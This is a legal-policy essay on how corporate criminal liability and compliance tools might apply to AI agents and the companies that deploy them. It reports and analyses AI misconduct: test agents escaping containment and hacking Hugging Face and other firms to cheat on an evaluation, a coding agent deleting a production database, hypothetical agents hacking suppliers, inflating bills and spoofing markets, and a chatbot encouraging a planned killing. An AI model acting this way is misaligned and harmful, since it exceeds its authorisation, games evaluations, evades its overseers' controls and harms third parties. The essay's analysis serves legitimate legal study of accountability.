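# What Corporate Criminal Compliance Teaches About Controlling AI Agents That Cannot Be Punished

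## Why companies and AI agents cannot be punished like people

Corporate criminal liability is the rule that a company, as distinct from the people who work for it, can commit a crime and be tried for it. The US Supreme Court accepted the rule in 1909, in a case against a railway. As Thomas recounts in *How and Why Corporations Became (and Remain) Persons Under the Criminal Law*, courts had long resisted it because a company has no mind of its own with which to intend a crime. Because a company also has no body to lock up, prosecutors still rely on fines, bargains over charges, outside inspectors and cases against individual officers.

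AI agents raise the same difficulty. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending messages, spending money or running code, with little step-by-step human direction. Its deployer is the company or person that puts it to work. The developer, which built the underlying model, may be someone else. Robinson (2026), in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*, describes an everyday case in which an agent reprices a supplier contract, emails the other side and books the order overnight, without any employee taking part. If the deal breaks the law, the company stood to gain from the illegal act, but perhaps no person decided on it.

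*Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (Abbott and Sarch, 2019) describes an art project that gave a program $100 in bitcoin each week to spend in an online marketplace. The program bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport. Swiss police seized the program and its purchases, and later returned everything except the drugs to the program's makers. The seizure deprived the makers of their program for a while, but it is hard to say how it harmed the program, if at all.

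US federal documents now call AI "Super Intelligence", or SI. President Trump ordered the change on 29 September 2026, and a week later the Justice Department told its staff to use the term in most circumstances, including in court, according to Goudsward (2026), in *US Justice Dept tells staff to call AI 'super intelligence'*. The new term has the same scope as the existing statutory definition of AI, which, as Robinson points out, is broad enough to include many ordinary business tools.

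### What punishment is for

Abbott and Sarch use the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's definition of punishment. Punishment must involve pain or some other unpleasant consequence, respond to a breach of legal rules, and fall on the actual or supposed offender. People other than the offender must impose it intentionally, with the authority of the legal system whose rules the offender broke. Lawyers usually say punishment has several aims: to deter the offender and others, to incapacitate the offender (for example, by imprisonment), to reform the offender, and to express society's blame. Many add retribution, the idea that wrongdoers should get what they deserve and no more.

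Deterrence requires someone who can foresee punishment and want to avoid it, and a company has such people. It also has money, often a licence it needs to trade, and managers who could lose pay or position if it loses either. Weigend's *Forms of Robot Liability* describes the hope that a company liable for its employees' crimes will select, train and supervise them carefully. The philosopher Philip Pettit adds that shareholders gain a reason to put checks on the board. Even John Hasnas, who thinks it unjust to punish innocent members of a group for what guilty members did, accepts that the threat works.

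Fines do not always deter companies. *Free Will, Responsibility, and the Corporation* (2025), a critique of corporate liability in the William & Mary Law Review Online, describes the case of Pacific Gas & Electric, the California utility that pleaded guilty in 2020 to 84 counts of manslaughter over a wildfire that destroyed the town of Paradise. The plea deal limited the criminal sentence to a $3.5 million fine. Three months later the company's equipment started another fire, which killed four people, and it has started dozens more since. Between 2019 and 2023 the company built $15.1 billion of wildfire-related costs into its customers' rates. The article concludes that fines could hardly deter such a company. One utility is not enough evidence for a conclusion about fines in general, though. Nobody can repair a neglected power network in three months, and a business that can recover its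 costs from captive customers is close to the worst case for deterrence, because much of the loss never reaches the people who run it.

An AI agent has no assets, though a few writers propose that the law give it some, and it may fear nothing. Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, argues that deterrence works only on those who can see that a choice they face resembles one for which someone else was punished. Abbott and Sarch accepted that the AI of 2019 did not respond to criminal sanctions in this way. An agent built on a present-day language model can at least read a threat of deletion, and may behave differently as a result. But its deployer could cause or reverse the same change by editing the agent's instructions, so a criminal statute aimed at the agent would probably add little.

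Abbott and Sarch nevertheless argue that punishing machines can be a deterrent. If a court destroys an agent, its developers, owners and users lose the income from it, and others like them will take more care. That seems right, but the punishment deters those people rather than the agent. A fine on the company reaches many of the same people, and a court can match the fine to the harm. Deployers lose very little when a court deletes one copy of an agent if they can quickly start another.

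### Why a training penalty does not deter

Developers routinely penalise AI systems during training, and using the same word for legal punishment causes confusion. Software sets the system a task, scores the result, and adjusts the system's internal numerical settings so that low-scoring behaviour becomes less likely. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (Ungless, Horne and Ross, 2025), a review of research on the public's wish to punish AI, classes these penalties as conditioning and distinguishes them from punishment by a court.

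The threat of prison gives a burglar a reason not to steal, even if he still wants to. It gives the same reason to people who have never been sentenced, because they also know about prison. A training penalty changes the system itself, without necessarily giving it a reason to behave differently. The penalty changes only the system whose parameters the developer adjusts, so it has no effect on a rival's agent. It has an advantage over threats because the change does not depend on how likely the agent thinks it is to get caught. However, the change may not hold up well in situations unlike those in training.

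Training also instils whatever behaviour the scoring happens to reward. Weigend gives the example of a drone whose trainers wanted it to stay inside a circle and head for the centre. When it strayed outside, they shut it off and someone carried it back in. A person would see the shutdown as a penalty, but the drone learned to leave the circle whenever it got near the edge, because leaving got it carried back inside.

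So an agent is hard to deter, but in some ways it is easier to incapacitate or reform than a company. When a regulator withdraws a company's licence, blameless employees lose their jobs. A deployer can stop an agent, or cut off its access to the bank account, and harm few people or none. But it is difficult to know what to stop. Ungless and colleagues ask who "the accused" would be when an AI system runs in many places or exists in several versions. An order that reached one copy but missed the others would achieve nothing.

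A company can reform because its people do, while an AI agent stays as it is until someone retrains or restricts it. Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, imagine a racist programmer who builds a system for approving mortgages. The programmer later sees the error of those beliefs, but the system goes on discriminating. If every member of a racist company had the same change of heart, they would begin to get rid of its racist policies. So if a company runs on agents, new managers with good intentions also have to find the old instructions.

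Law and public feeling diverge on blame, one of the aims of punishment. Pacific Gas & Electric's chief executive took responsibility in court on behalf of 23,000 employees. He had not worked there at the time of the fire, but he was present to hear the condemnation. When an AI agent causes harm, nobody is there to hear it, but people still want to condemn the agent. In experiments by Gabriel Lima and colleagues, which Ungless and colleagues review, participants held AI systems moderately responsible for harm and wanted to punish them. The same participants doubted that punishment would deter the systems or serve as retribution, and most would not grant them the assets or independence that Lima's team thought punishment presupposes. In an older experiment, people gave up some of their own money so that a computer program that had cheated them would get less, and later recognised that money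 means nothing to a computer.

Ungless and colleagues fear a "satisfaction gap", in which victims see a company or a developer convicted and still feel that the culprit got away. No one has yet measured this gap. Companies may also be glad to let the machine take the blame. Air Canada tried something similar with its customer-service chatbot and lost; the ruling made the airline as responsible for the chatbot's accuracy as for its website's.

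### The agent as a company and the agent as an employee

Writers often compare AI agents to both companies and employees without noting the difference, but the two comparisons lead to different defendants. If an agent is like a company, the defendant is the agent itself, an artificial entity that the law chooses to treat as a person and convicts in its own name. If an agent is like an employee, the defendant is the company that uses it, and the agent's conduct is part of the evidence.

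Weigend argues that robots cannot at present be criminals, but that a company could be held responsible for harm done by robots that it controls and that work for its benefit. A legislature can also treat a machine as the actor without holding it liable, as Michigan did in a 2016 statute that Weigend discusses in a note. The statute treats an automated driving system as the driver when determining whether a vehicle obeyed traffic law, and one commentator reads it as a ground for holding the manufacturer liable.

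The comparison with employees also has limits. An employee who commits a crime at work risks prison, and can save himself by testifying against the boss. Corporate enforcement relies on that fear. When an agent does the employee's job, only the employer can be deterred. Mihailis Diamantis, a scholar of corporate crime, warns that if companies were not held responsible for what their machines did, they might replace staff with machines to escape liability. Weigend agrees, but notes that an agent's act involves no blameworthy human decision that the law could attribute to the company. He would therefore look for fault in the company itself, and convict only if its people were at least negligent in programming, testing or supervising the machine.

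### Whether corporate guilt shows that machines can be guilty

The idea that an AI agent could itself be guilty owes much of its appeal to the comparison with companies. Lawrence Solum pointed out in 1992 that companies face criminal liability even though they are not human. Gabriel Hallevy, the best-known advocate of punishing AI, argues that if a legal system attributes freedom and a body to an abstraction like a company, it can hardly refuse to do so for AI systems, which imitate human attributes much better. Ying Hu likens a robot's "moral algorithms" to a company's internal procedures for reaching decisions. She reasons that if acts that follow from those procedures count as the company's intentional acts, the robot's acts should count as intentional too.

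Bhargava and Velasquez reply that companies, unlike AI agents, consist of people and act through them. The usual reasons for and against blaming a company both depend on those people. Blame leads a company's members to change how it works, but it also makes innocent staff and shareholders suffer. Somebody, typically the shareholders, feels it when a court punishes a company, but nobody does when the court punishes a machine.

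They then dispute corporate guilt itself. If the people who carried out a corporate crime are to blame for it, the company has an excuse, because it could only do what its members made it do. If none of them is to blame, it does not follow that the company is, just as a defaced painting does not prove that a particular museum visitor is guilty. Someone would still have to show how the company's own intentions brought the act about. If that is right, corporate guilt is harder to defend than machine guilt, and so is a weak basis for arguing that machines can be guilty.

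Bhargava and Velasquez leave open whether machines can be guilty. They suggest that the case for machine guilt might be stronger without the comparison to companies, since a machine that acts by itself lacks a company's excuse that others act for it. They also concede that the law can simply declare anything guilty, as it did when it convicted pigs and attributed crimes to beetles and snails. Weigend's objection is more practical. A company makes decisions through its governing bodies, and through its managers it can feel a threat, compensate victims and change its behavior. Today's robots can do none of this, although he does not rule out that later ones might.

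People usually take part in deploying an autonomous agent, even though they may take no part in a particular act, so Bhargava and Velasquez seem to go too far when they say that no human being takes part in what the agent does. Diamantis counts four kinds of control over an algorithm: the power to design it, to switch it off, to modify it and to override its decisions. Somebody at the deployer can nearly always switch the agent off, and that person can have been careless about an act without having chosen it.

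The history of corporate guilt also supports convicting the company that deploys an AI agent, whether or not the agent itself is guilty. In Thomas's account, nineteenth-century courts came to treat companies as persons for practical reasons, once companies had become complex enough for the label to make sense. An advocate of machine guilt could apply that reasoning to a sufficiently capable agent. But Thomas finds that fairness weighed heavily with those courts, which would not expose individuals to criminal punishment while sparing companies. By the same principle, a company that breaks the law with an agent should not fare better than a rival that does so with a clerk.

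In some cases, there may still be no one to convict. Abbott and Sarch imagine two competent programmers whose separate contributions to a self-driving car interact in a way neither could reasonably have foreseen, so that the car steers into people in striped shirts. They think there is a coherent case for punishing the machine, but they reject it because the drawbacks would be too great. One is that a conviction would suggest that the machine is an actor on a par with a human being. They prefer modest changes to the criminal law for people and perhaps wider civil liability. They also expect almost all crimes involving AI to trace back to some person.

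### The tools and their target

The instruments that prosecutors and courts use on companies are these:

- A fine takes money from the company, and in US federal courts its size depends partly on a culpability score, a points total that reflects how the company behaved before and after the offence.
- A compliance programme is a company's own set of rules, training, controls, reporting channels and audits against offences, and a good one earns lenient treatment.
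- Voluntary self-disclosure means that the company reports its own offence before prosecutors learn of it.
- Under a deferred prosecution agreement prosecutors file charges and drop them later if the company keeps its promises.
- A non-prosecution agreement is a similar bargain in which prosecutors file no charges.
- A declination is a decision not to charge, sometimes on condition that the company gives up its gains.
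- A monitor is an outsider who checks and reports on whether the company is keeping to a settlement or court order.
- A failure-to-prevent offence makes a company guilty when someone acting for it offends, unless it had reasonable procedures to stop this.
- The responsible corporate officer doctrine makes some officers guilty of certain regulatory offences that they had the power to prevent, without proof that they knew.

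All of them need a party with something to lose, so the practical target is the deployer. The deployer chose to delegate the task, decides what the agent may access, benefits from the work, and can stop the agent. The developer can matter as much in some cases, since often only the developer can retrain the model. But a developer may be hard to identify or far removed from the act, and thousands of people may have contributed to open-source software.

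The US Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance on 3 December for judging compliance programmes at companies that "develop, deploy, or use SI". Robinson reports that, under the memorandum, handing a task to an AI system shields neither the company nor its people from criminal law. Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, quotes its warning that instructions to "follow the law" do not by themselves show that controls work. But the memorandum says that unexpected behaviour by a system does not on its own create criminal liability. For most crimes, prosecutors must still prove mens rea, the guilty state of mind that the offence requires, and if an agent acted overnight, it may be unclear whose state of mind they should examine.

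## Deciding whether a company answers for its agent's act

A manufacturer uses an AI agent to buy parts and tells it to get the best price it can and to obey the law. One night the agent enters a supplier's internal computer system without permission and finds the lowest prices the supplier will accept, which it uses in a negotiation the next morning. The intrusion also disables the supplier's ordering system, and the supplier loses $20 million. Nobody at the manufacturer told the agent to enter the system or knew that it had until afterwards.

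If a human buyer had done the same thing, an American court could convict the manufacturer along with the buyer. With an AI agent, the manufacturer would probably escape conviction, because the crime requires a guilty mind and no employee had one. How wide this mens rea gap is depends on a country's attribution rules, which determine whose acts and thoughts count as the company's.

### The American rule

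Under the American rule, respondeat superior ("let the master answer"), a company is guilty of a crime that its employee commits within the scope of the job and at least partly to benefit the company. The rule began in civil law to make employers pay for harm their staff did at work. The U.S. Supreme Court brought it into federal criminal law in *New York Central and Hudson River Railroad Company v. United States* (1909).

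Two of the railway's traffic managers had agreed to refund part of the published rate for sugar so that a Detroit dealer would not send its sugar by water instead. Shippers paid the full rate from New York to Detroit, usually 23 cents per 100 pounds, and the railway later refunded five cents. The trial court fined the assistant traffic manager $6,000 and the railway $108,000. The railway objected that the fine punished innocent stockholders, and that its directors had no power to authorise a crime. The justices answered that companies already paid damages for what their staff did at work, even against express orders, and that a criminal penalty went "only a step farther". They added that laws against these refunds had failed while prosecutors could punish only individuals, because the companies got the benefit.

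The purchasing agent's conduct meets most of the test. Dealing with suppliers was its job, and the manufacturer got cheaper parts. The instruction to obey the law would not help the manufacturer much, since a company usually cannot escape liability by showing that it told a human buyer the same. The agent's access may matter more than its instructions. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a coding agent at PocketOS, a small software company, that deleted the company's main database in about nine seconds. The coding agent broke its written safety rules but stayed within the access that the company's systems gave it.

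The test fails on the requirement of a guilty mind. In 1909 the justices were willing to charge a company with the "knowledge and purposes of their agents", but the agents they had in mind were people. Diamantis argues in *The Problem of Algorithmic Corporate Misconduct* that respondeat superior cannot apply to an algorithm, because it is not an employee and has no mental state for a court to attribute to the company. The obvious charge here is under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US statute against hacking. Some versions of the offence require only recklessness about the damage, or no fault about it at all, but prosecutors must still prove that someone accessed the computer intentionally, so an employee's carelessness is not enough.

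Contract law has no such difficulty. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) cites a Connecticut statute under which two companies' electronic agents can make a contract even if no individual knew of it. So the manufacturer could have a valid contract for the parts its agent bought but be innocent of the intrusion that lowered their price.

*Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* (Peterson and Nolette, 2025), by two defence lawyers, gives two other examples. In the first, a struggling hospital uses an agent to bill the government and instructs it to maximise receipts without breaking the law. After some months the agent starts entering billing codes that inflate what the government pays. Health care fraud requires someone to act "knowingly and willfully", and no employee did. In the second, a trading firm unwittingly trains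 its agent on a copy of the federal code from before 2010, when Congress explicitly outlawed "spoofing" (placing bids or offers that one intends to cancel, so as to move the market). The agent spoofs on a large scale. A human trader who relied on the same outdated copy would have no excuse, because the offence requires knowledge of what one is doing, not of the law against it. But the firm's staff did not know that the agent was spoofing. They may have been negligent in checking it, but negligence is not enough for either crime.

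American courts have sometimes added together what different employees knew. In 1987 a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of the Bank of New England for failing to report a customer's large cash withdrawals, after the trial judge told jurors to treat the bank's knowledge as the total of its employees' knowledge. This doctrine, called collective knowledge, suits a company that divides a task so finely that nobody sees all of it. At the manufacturer, an engineer might have known that the agent could reach outside systems, and a buyer might have known that the supplier had not granted access. But nobody knew that the agent was entering the supplier's system, so combining what employees knew would not show that the company knew it either. Intent is also hard to establish from scattered pieces of knowledge. Peterson and Nolette quote a 2009 ruling by the federal appeals court in Washington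 that corporate criminal liability "depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees".

The result could change if somebody deliberately avoided learning what the agent was doing. Suppose that a month earlier the head of purchasing saw the agent trying to get into another supplier's system, thought it would probably try again, and switched off the alerts so she wouldn't find out. The law treats this wilful blindness as knowledge, and prosecutors could attribute her knowledge to the manufacturer in the usual way. They would have a much weaker case if she had never read the alerts. A company that relies on this rule is therefore safer if its managers know little about what its agents do.

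### The British rules

To convict a company, British prosecutors traditionally had to show that its "directing mind and will" had committed the crime. In practice that meant a board member, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). In 1971 the House of Lords cleared the supermarket chain Tesco over mispriced washing powder because the branch manager who had failed to check the shelves was too junior to count as the company. Critics complained that large companies were especially hard to convict under this test because their boards delegate so much.

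Parliament has since widened the rule twice. From December 2023 a company could be guilty of certain economic crimes if a senior manager committed them while acting within their actual or apparent authority. Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act extended this to every criminal offence from 29 June 2026. A senior manager is anyone who plays a significant role in running, or making decisions about, the whole or a substantial part of an organisation's activities. Slaughter and May think this could include regional managers and heads of divisions. According to a legal note on Mondaq, prosecutors need not show the organisation knew of the manager's conduct. The act only has to be of a type that the manager was authorised to do, or that someone in that position would ordinarily do.

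In some ways the new rule is harsher than the American one. The crime need not benefit the company, so in theory a company could be guilty of a fraud in which a manager stole from it. Having had reasonable procedures is also no defence, as Hargreaves (2026) warns company lawyers in *Section 250*. By May 2026, however, prosecutors had not brought any cases under the 2023 version, so nobody knows how far down the hierarchy courts will apply it.

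The manufacturer would escape liability under both the old rule and the new one. Its head of purchasing may well be a senior manager, but she committed no offence by telling an agent to get a good price. The British offence of unauthorised access to a computer requires a person to intend to gain access and to know that the access is unauthorised. The agent may do much of a senior manager's work, but the senior manager statute covers only humans. If the company handed the whole purchasing department to agents, it would have fewer people whose crimes could count as its own.

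The failure-to-prevent-fraud offence, in force since September 2025, does not require wrongdoing by anyone in management. It covers fraud by a large company's employees, subsidiaries and other "associated persons" who intend to benefit the company or its clients, and reasonable procedures are a defence. Hacking is not on the statute's list of frauds, so prosecutors would have to rely on some deception along the way, for example if the agent signed in as one of the supplier's staff. Even then, they would have to prove that an associated person committed the fraud and was dishonest. If software carried out the deception, the manufacturer is again not liable, however poor its procedures were.

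### The 2026 intrusions

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped from a supposedly sealed environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, and found they had accessed five customer datasets. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) describes the disclosures that followed. Anthropic reported that its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing. Meta blamed a "misconfiguration" for a test in which a model reached the internet and hacked another company, and Google made a similar disclosure.

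In these cases the company that built the model was also running it, so no separate deployer could share the blame. But respondeat superior fits these cases even less well than it fits the purchasing agent's. OpenAI's models were being tested on their hacking ability, so some kind of hacking was part of the job, but Hugging Face was not an authorised target. It is also unclear how OpenAI stood to benefit from a model that cheated on its own evaluation. According to the companies, no employee wanted the intrusions to happen.

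Former prosecutors disagreed about what could follow. Kiran Raj, once a senior Justice Department official, told Tucker it would be "a pretty big stretch" to say that the companies were trying to do this, and that prosecutors would find it hard to attribute an agent's intention to them. Michael Zweiback, who once ran a cybercrime section in the US attorney's office in Los Angeles, thought the department had statutes it could use against a company that tested its agents recklessly. If an agent then caused substantial damage to others, prosecutors would have to decide whether to make an example of the company. Raj seems to have the stronger argument about the hacking statute, which requires intentional access. Zweiback may be right about other laws, but he did not name one.

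The FBI's director, Kash Patel, took a narrower view. He told a congressional hearing in September that the bureau should go after people who create models "with the intention to commit a criminal act", but could not punish people who had made something lawful that a criminal then altered. That distinction is reasonable for misuse, but nobody had altered the models in these tests, which were running under their makers' control. Under Patel's test, the FBI would not investigate any of the four companies on the facts they have disclosed. The bureau had announced no investigation by late September. Todd Blanche, the attorney general, said only that the Justice Department would investigate anyone associated with AI who broke criminal law.

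A company's second accident is harder to excuse than its first. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compared the developers to a tiger's owner who leaves the cage unlocked, not wanting the tiger to hurt anyone but knowing that it could. According to the California lawsuit described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, and had publicly disclosed 27. If that is true, OpenAI could hardly call another escape unforeseeable. But we cannot estimate how likely an escape was in any one test without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran. A company can also know that some agent will probably escape one day without intending it to break into a particular company.

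Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, objects to talk of machines going rogue. According to Brinsa, he said in September that when companies had claimed a system escaped human control, audit trails later showed it had done what it was told. That may be true of some incidents, but it is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's acknowledgment in an August report that models under test had bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet.

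State officials have mostly turned to civil law, as Peterson and Nolette predicted prosecutors might. In August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records of the intrusion, including notes an agent left itself about escaping its controls, as Stan reported in *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena to find out whether OpenAI had broken consumer protection law, according to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

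California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging in its complaint that about 700 agents carried out the attack over roughly two and a half days. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's security practices. The state claims public nuisance and unfair competition, which under California law includes misleading the public. Neither claim depends on whether anyone at OpenAI meant its agents to break in. The state also accuses the company of obstructing its inquiry by answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026).

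OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the incident, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

Civil law is easier to use, but the penalties may be small. California wants $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If a court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the penalties would total $400,000. They could be far higher if the court counted each person OpenAI allegedly misled. The state also wants the company to give up any profits from the practices and to change them. An order to change how OpenAI tests its agents would probably matter more to the company than the penalties.

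### Florida's investigation of OpenAI

In April 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into whether OpenAI shared responsibility for a 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed two people. Prosecutors had read the accused gunman's conversations with ChatGPT. His office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026) quotes Uthmeier as saying that if ChatGPT were a person, it "would be facing charges for murder". Under Florida law, anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime can be as guilty as the person who commits it.

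OpenAI denies responsibility. Its spokeswoman, Kate Waters, said ChatGPT had given factual answers available in public sources and "did not encourage or promote illegal or harmful activity". She added that the company had volunteered information to the police and was still cooperating, according to Schneider's *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI to see if ChatGPT is responsible* (2026).

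Even if the messages were worse than OpenAI says, proving a guilty mind would still be a problem. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, discusses an English case in which a chatbot on the companion app Replika did encourage a crime. In 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail told the chatbot he believed his purpose was to kill the Queen, and it replied, "That's very wise." Police arrested him in the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow. The judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason he acted. Krook thinks a person who had written those messages would probably have been guilty, since English courts accept very slight encouragement. But an accessory must also intend to assist or encourage the crime. The judge did not focus on whether the company behind the app was liable.

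Florida would probably need to find someone at OpenAI who had the necessary intention, or persuade a court to treat the chatbot as an employee. The subpoena suggests that prosecutors are looking for such a person. They demanded OpenAI's policies and training materials on users who threaten harm and on reporting crimes to the police, along with organisation charts showing who its managers were on three dates. The case would be much stronger if a manager had read the conversations and chosen to do nothing. If a general policy had simply failed to catch the conversations, that would suggest negligence at most.

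The investigation was still open in September. Florida has also sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, according to WUWF's *AG Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026). In September Uthmeier also proposed a law that would make any company liable if it owns, controls or distributes an AI product that takes part in a crime. CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies* lists the penalties as heavy fines, payments to victims, court-ordered monitors and suspension of the company's activity in the state. Uthmeier would have less need for this law if he were sure that existing law covered chatbots. The legislature cannot take up the proposal before March 2027 unless someone calls a special session.

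### Objective standards

Ayres and Balkin propose replacing the search for an AI agent's intention with two existing legal techniques. Courts already use these when they cannot find out what someone was thinking, or when the defendant is an organisation without a single mind. The first is to ascribe an intention, by presuming that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. The second is to judge conduct by an external standard, such as what a reasonable person would have done. Where a crime or civil wrong by a human requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness, the people who design, maintain and use an AI program would instead have to show reasonable care.

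Ayres and Balkin apply this approach to defamation. Suppose someone asks a language model for a list of a person's crimes, and the output includes crimes the person didn't commit. If the person is a public figure, American law requires proof that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. It makes little sense to ask what a model knew or disregarded, so Ayres and Balkin would ask whether its designers took reasonable care in choosing training material, filtering the output and testing for errors.

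Their justification is that the law requires proof of a person's actual state of mind mainly to protect human freedom. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, a case about online threats, the Supreme Court required prosecutors to show that the defendant had some understanding that his messages were threatening, because people might otherwise keep quiet for fear of being wrongly prosecuted. A program has no freedom for the law to protect, and it does not keep quiet for fear of prosecution.

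This is convincing about the program, but the defendant would be a company, and fear of prosecution can certainly deter the people who run it from pursuing a useful project. I would give that little weight here, though, because a company that takes reasonable care has little to fear from a standard that requires only that. The worse problem is that the two techniques can give different answers. If a court ascribes an intention to the purchasing agent and attributes it to the manufacturer, the manufacturer is guilty of intentional hacking however careful it was. If the court asks only about reasonable care, the outcome depends on what the manufacturer did to limit and monitor the agent. Telling the agent to obey the law would not be enough if it could reach outside systems and nobody checked which ones it accessed. Ayres and Balkin's own examples are defamation and copyright, where the usual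 remedy is money, and they do not settle which technique should decide a criminal case.

### Treating the software as part of the company

In *The Extended Corporate Mind*, Diamantis would keep the requirement of a guilty mind but change where courts look for it. The argument starts from a philosophical thesis that a mind includes anything that sufficiently assists thought, so a person's mind can extend to a calculator or a card index. On this view, a company's mind can extend to its algorithms. When a company uses an algorithm to do an employee's job, courts would treat it as having the same mental state as a company whose employees behaved in the same way. A human buyer who broke into a supplier's system and used the prices in a negotiation would plainly have known what he was doing, so the manufacturer whose agent did the same would be guilty.

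This convicts a company when every person in it is innocent, which is the usual complaint. Weigend made a similar point about the lack of any blameworthy human decision. But respondeat superior already convicts companies whose directors and shareholders knew nothing, and the manufacturer would fare no worse than a rival with a dishonest buyer. Diamantis also expects companies seeking to escape liability to automate before they have tested their systems properly. That incentive seems real, although he offers it as a prediction, not a measured effect.

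Comparing an agent to an employee is harder when no employee could have done what the agent did. If 700 of a company's staff attacked a website for two and a half days to cheat on a test, the company's state of mind would not be obvious. Courts would also have to decide which company's mind the software is part of. *Employed Algorithms* (Diamantis, 2022) proposes that a company "employs" an algorithm if it substantially controls the algorithm and substantially benefits from it. The manufacturer easily meets this test because it sets the agent's tasks and gets the cheap parts. The developer might also meet it if it can change the model at any time and collects a fee for each purchase.

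Other writers have worked on how to prove what the software was doing. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, propose factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional, without making the system a legal person. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) proposes ways to measure what a company knows when its AI systems hold the information. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, would use a system's pursuit of goals as a stand-in for intent, its predictions for foresight, and its safety design as evidence of care. They would then map how the developer, deployer and user each shaped the result.

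Peterson and Nolette doubt that anyone could establish an agent's intent, because its inner workings are mostly opaque. The notes that OpenAI's agent left itself suggest there may be more evidence than Peterson and Nolette expected, although what a model writes is an imperfect guide to why it acts. In the manufacturer's case, a log in which the agent planned the intrusion would help rule out an accident. The log would still not show that any employee intended the intrusion, so a prosecutor would need a rule like Diamantis's to use it.

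### Systems intentionality

The Australian legal scholar Elise Bant has developed a related idea, "systems intentionality", which holds that a company shows its intentions through the systems, policies and practices it adopts and keeps. A court can identify the company's intention from these without finding an individual who had it. On this view, if a lender's sales process reliably traps customers who cannot repay, the lender intends to trap them, even if its directors deny it.

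This works best for conduct a company repeats. The manufacturer's system aimed at low prices, and one intrusion against instructions looks more like a malfunction than a policy, so the manufacturer would probably not be guilty. If it found out and left the agent running with the same access, a second intrusion would be much easier to treat as the manufacturer's own choice. That result seems fairer to a careful company than Diamantis's, but there would be no conviction for the harm to the first supplier.

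Under Australian federal criminal law, prosecutors can prove a company's intention by showing that its culture encouraged or tolerated the offence. But they must still attribute the forbidden act to the company through an employee, agent or officer, so a court would have to decide whether software can be an "agent" in that sense.

### Strict liability

Legislatures could also relax or remove the requirement of a guilty mind. Peterson and Nolette suggest that they might lower it to negligence for some crimes, or remove it for others. Krook would make users strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, and developers strictly liable for public harm and systemic risks. He would keep intent-based offences for people who knowingly get around an AI system's safeguards. Florida's proposal, as reported, would come close to imposing strict liability on any company that owns, controls or distributes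 the product.

Under a strict offence of causing an unauthorised intrusion, the manufacturer is guilty once prosecutors prove that its agent got in. The rule is simple, and a company cannot escape liability by keeping its managers ignorant. But it treats a manufacturer that restricted its agent and tested it for months the same as one that gave its agent every password. That may be acceptable for compensation, since somebody has to bear the $20 million loss and the supplier did nothing wrong. A criminal conviction also expresses blame, and the careful manufacturer has done little to deserve it.

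The failure-to-prevent model sits between strict liability and a requirement of intent, and it could cover AI agents with two changes. Parliament would have to add unauthorised access to the list of offences, and let prosecutors rely on what an agent did without proving that any person was dishonest. The manufacturer would then be guilty unless it could show that it had reasonable procedures. This is close to Ayres and Balkin's standard of reasonable care, except that the company has to prove its care. A conviction for failure to prevent would also describe the wrong more accurately than one for intentional hacking. Slaughter and May expect a company convicted of failing to prevent an offence to face less risk of exclusion from public contracts than one convicted of the offence itself.

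## Setting fines so that companies look for their own offences

If prosecutors do convict the manufacturer, the court has to set the fine. Economists usually start from Gary Becker's 1968 rule that an offender should expect to pay at least as much as the offence costs other people. Because many offenders aren't caught, the fine on those who are has to be larger than the harm they did. The court finds the minimum fine by dividing the harm by the chance of detection. If an offence does $10 million of harm and the authorities detect one in four, the fine should be at least $40 million. A company that commits four such offences will then pay $40 million on average, which is the harm from all four. If the fine were only $20 million, the company would expect to pay $5 million per offence, and would profit on average from any offence that brought in more than that.

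*Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) explains why a government cannot dismiss most of its investigators and rely on enormous fines to deter individuals. Few employees could pay $40 million. Prison is expensive, and a long sentence for a minor offence seems unjust even if the police rarely catch anyone. Very large penalties can also frighten innocent people into pleading guilty. And people seem to respond more to a likely small fine than to an unlikely large one.

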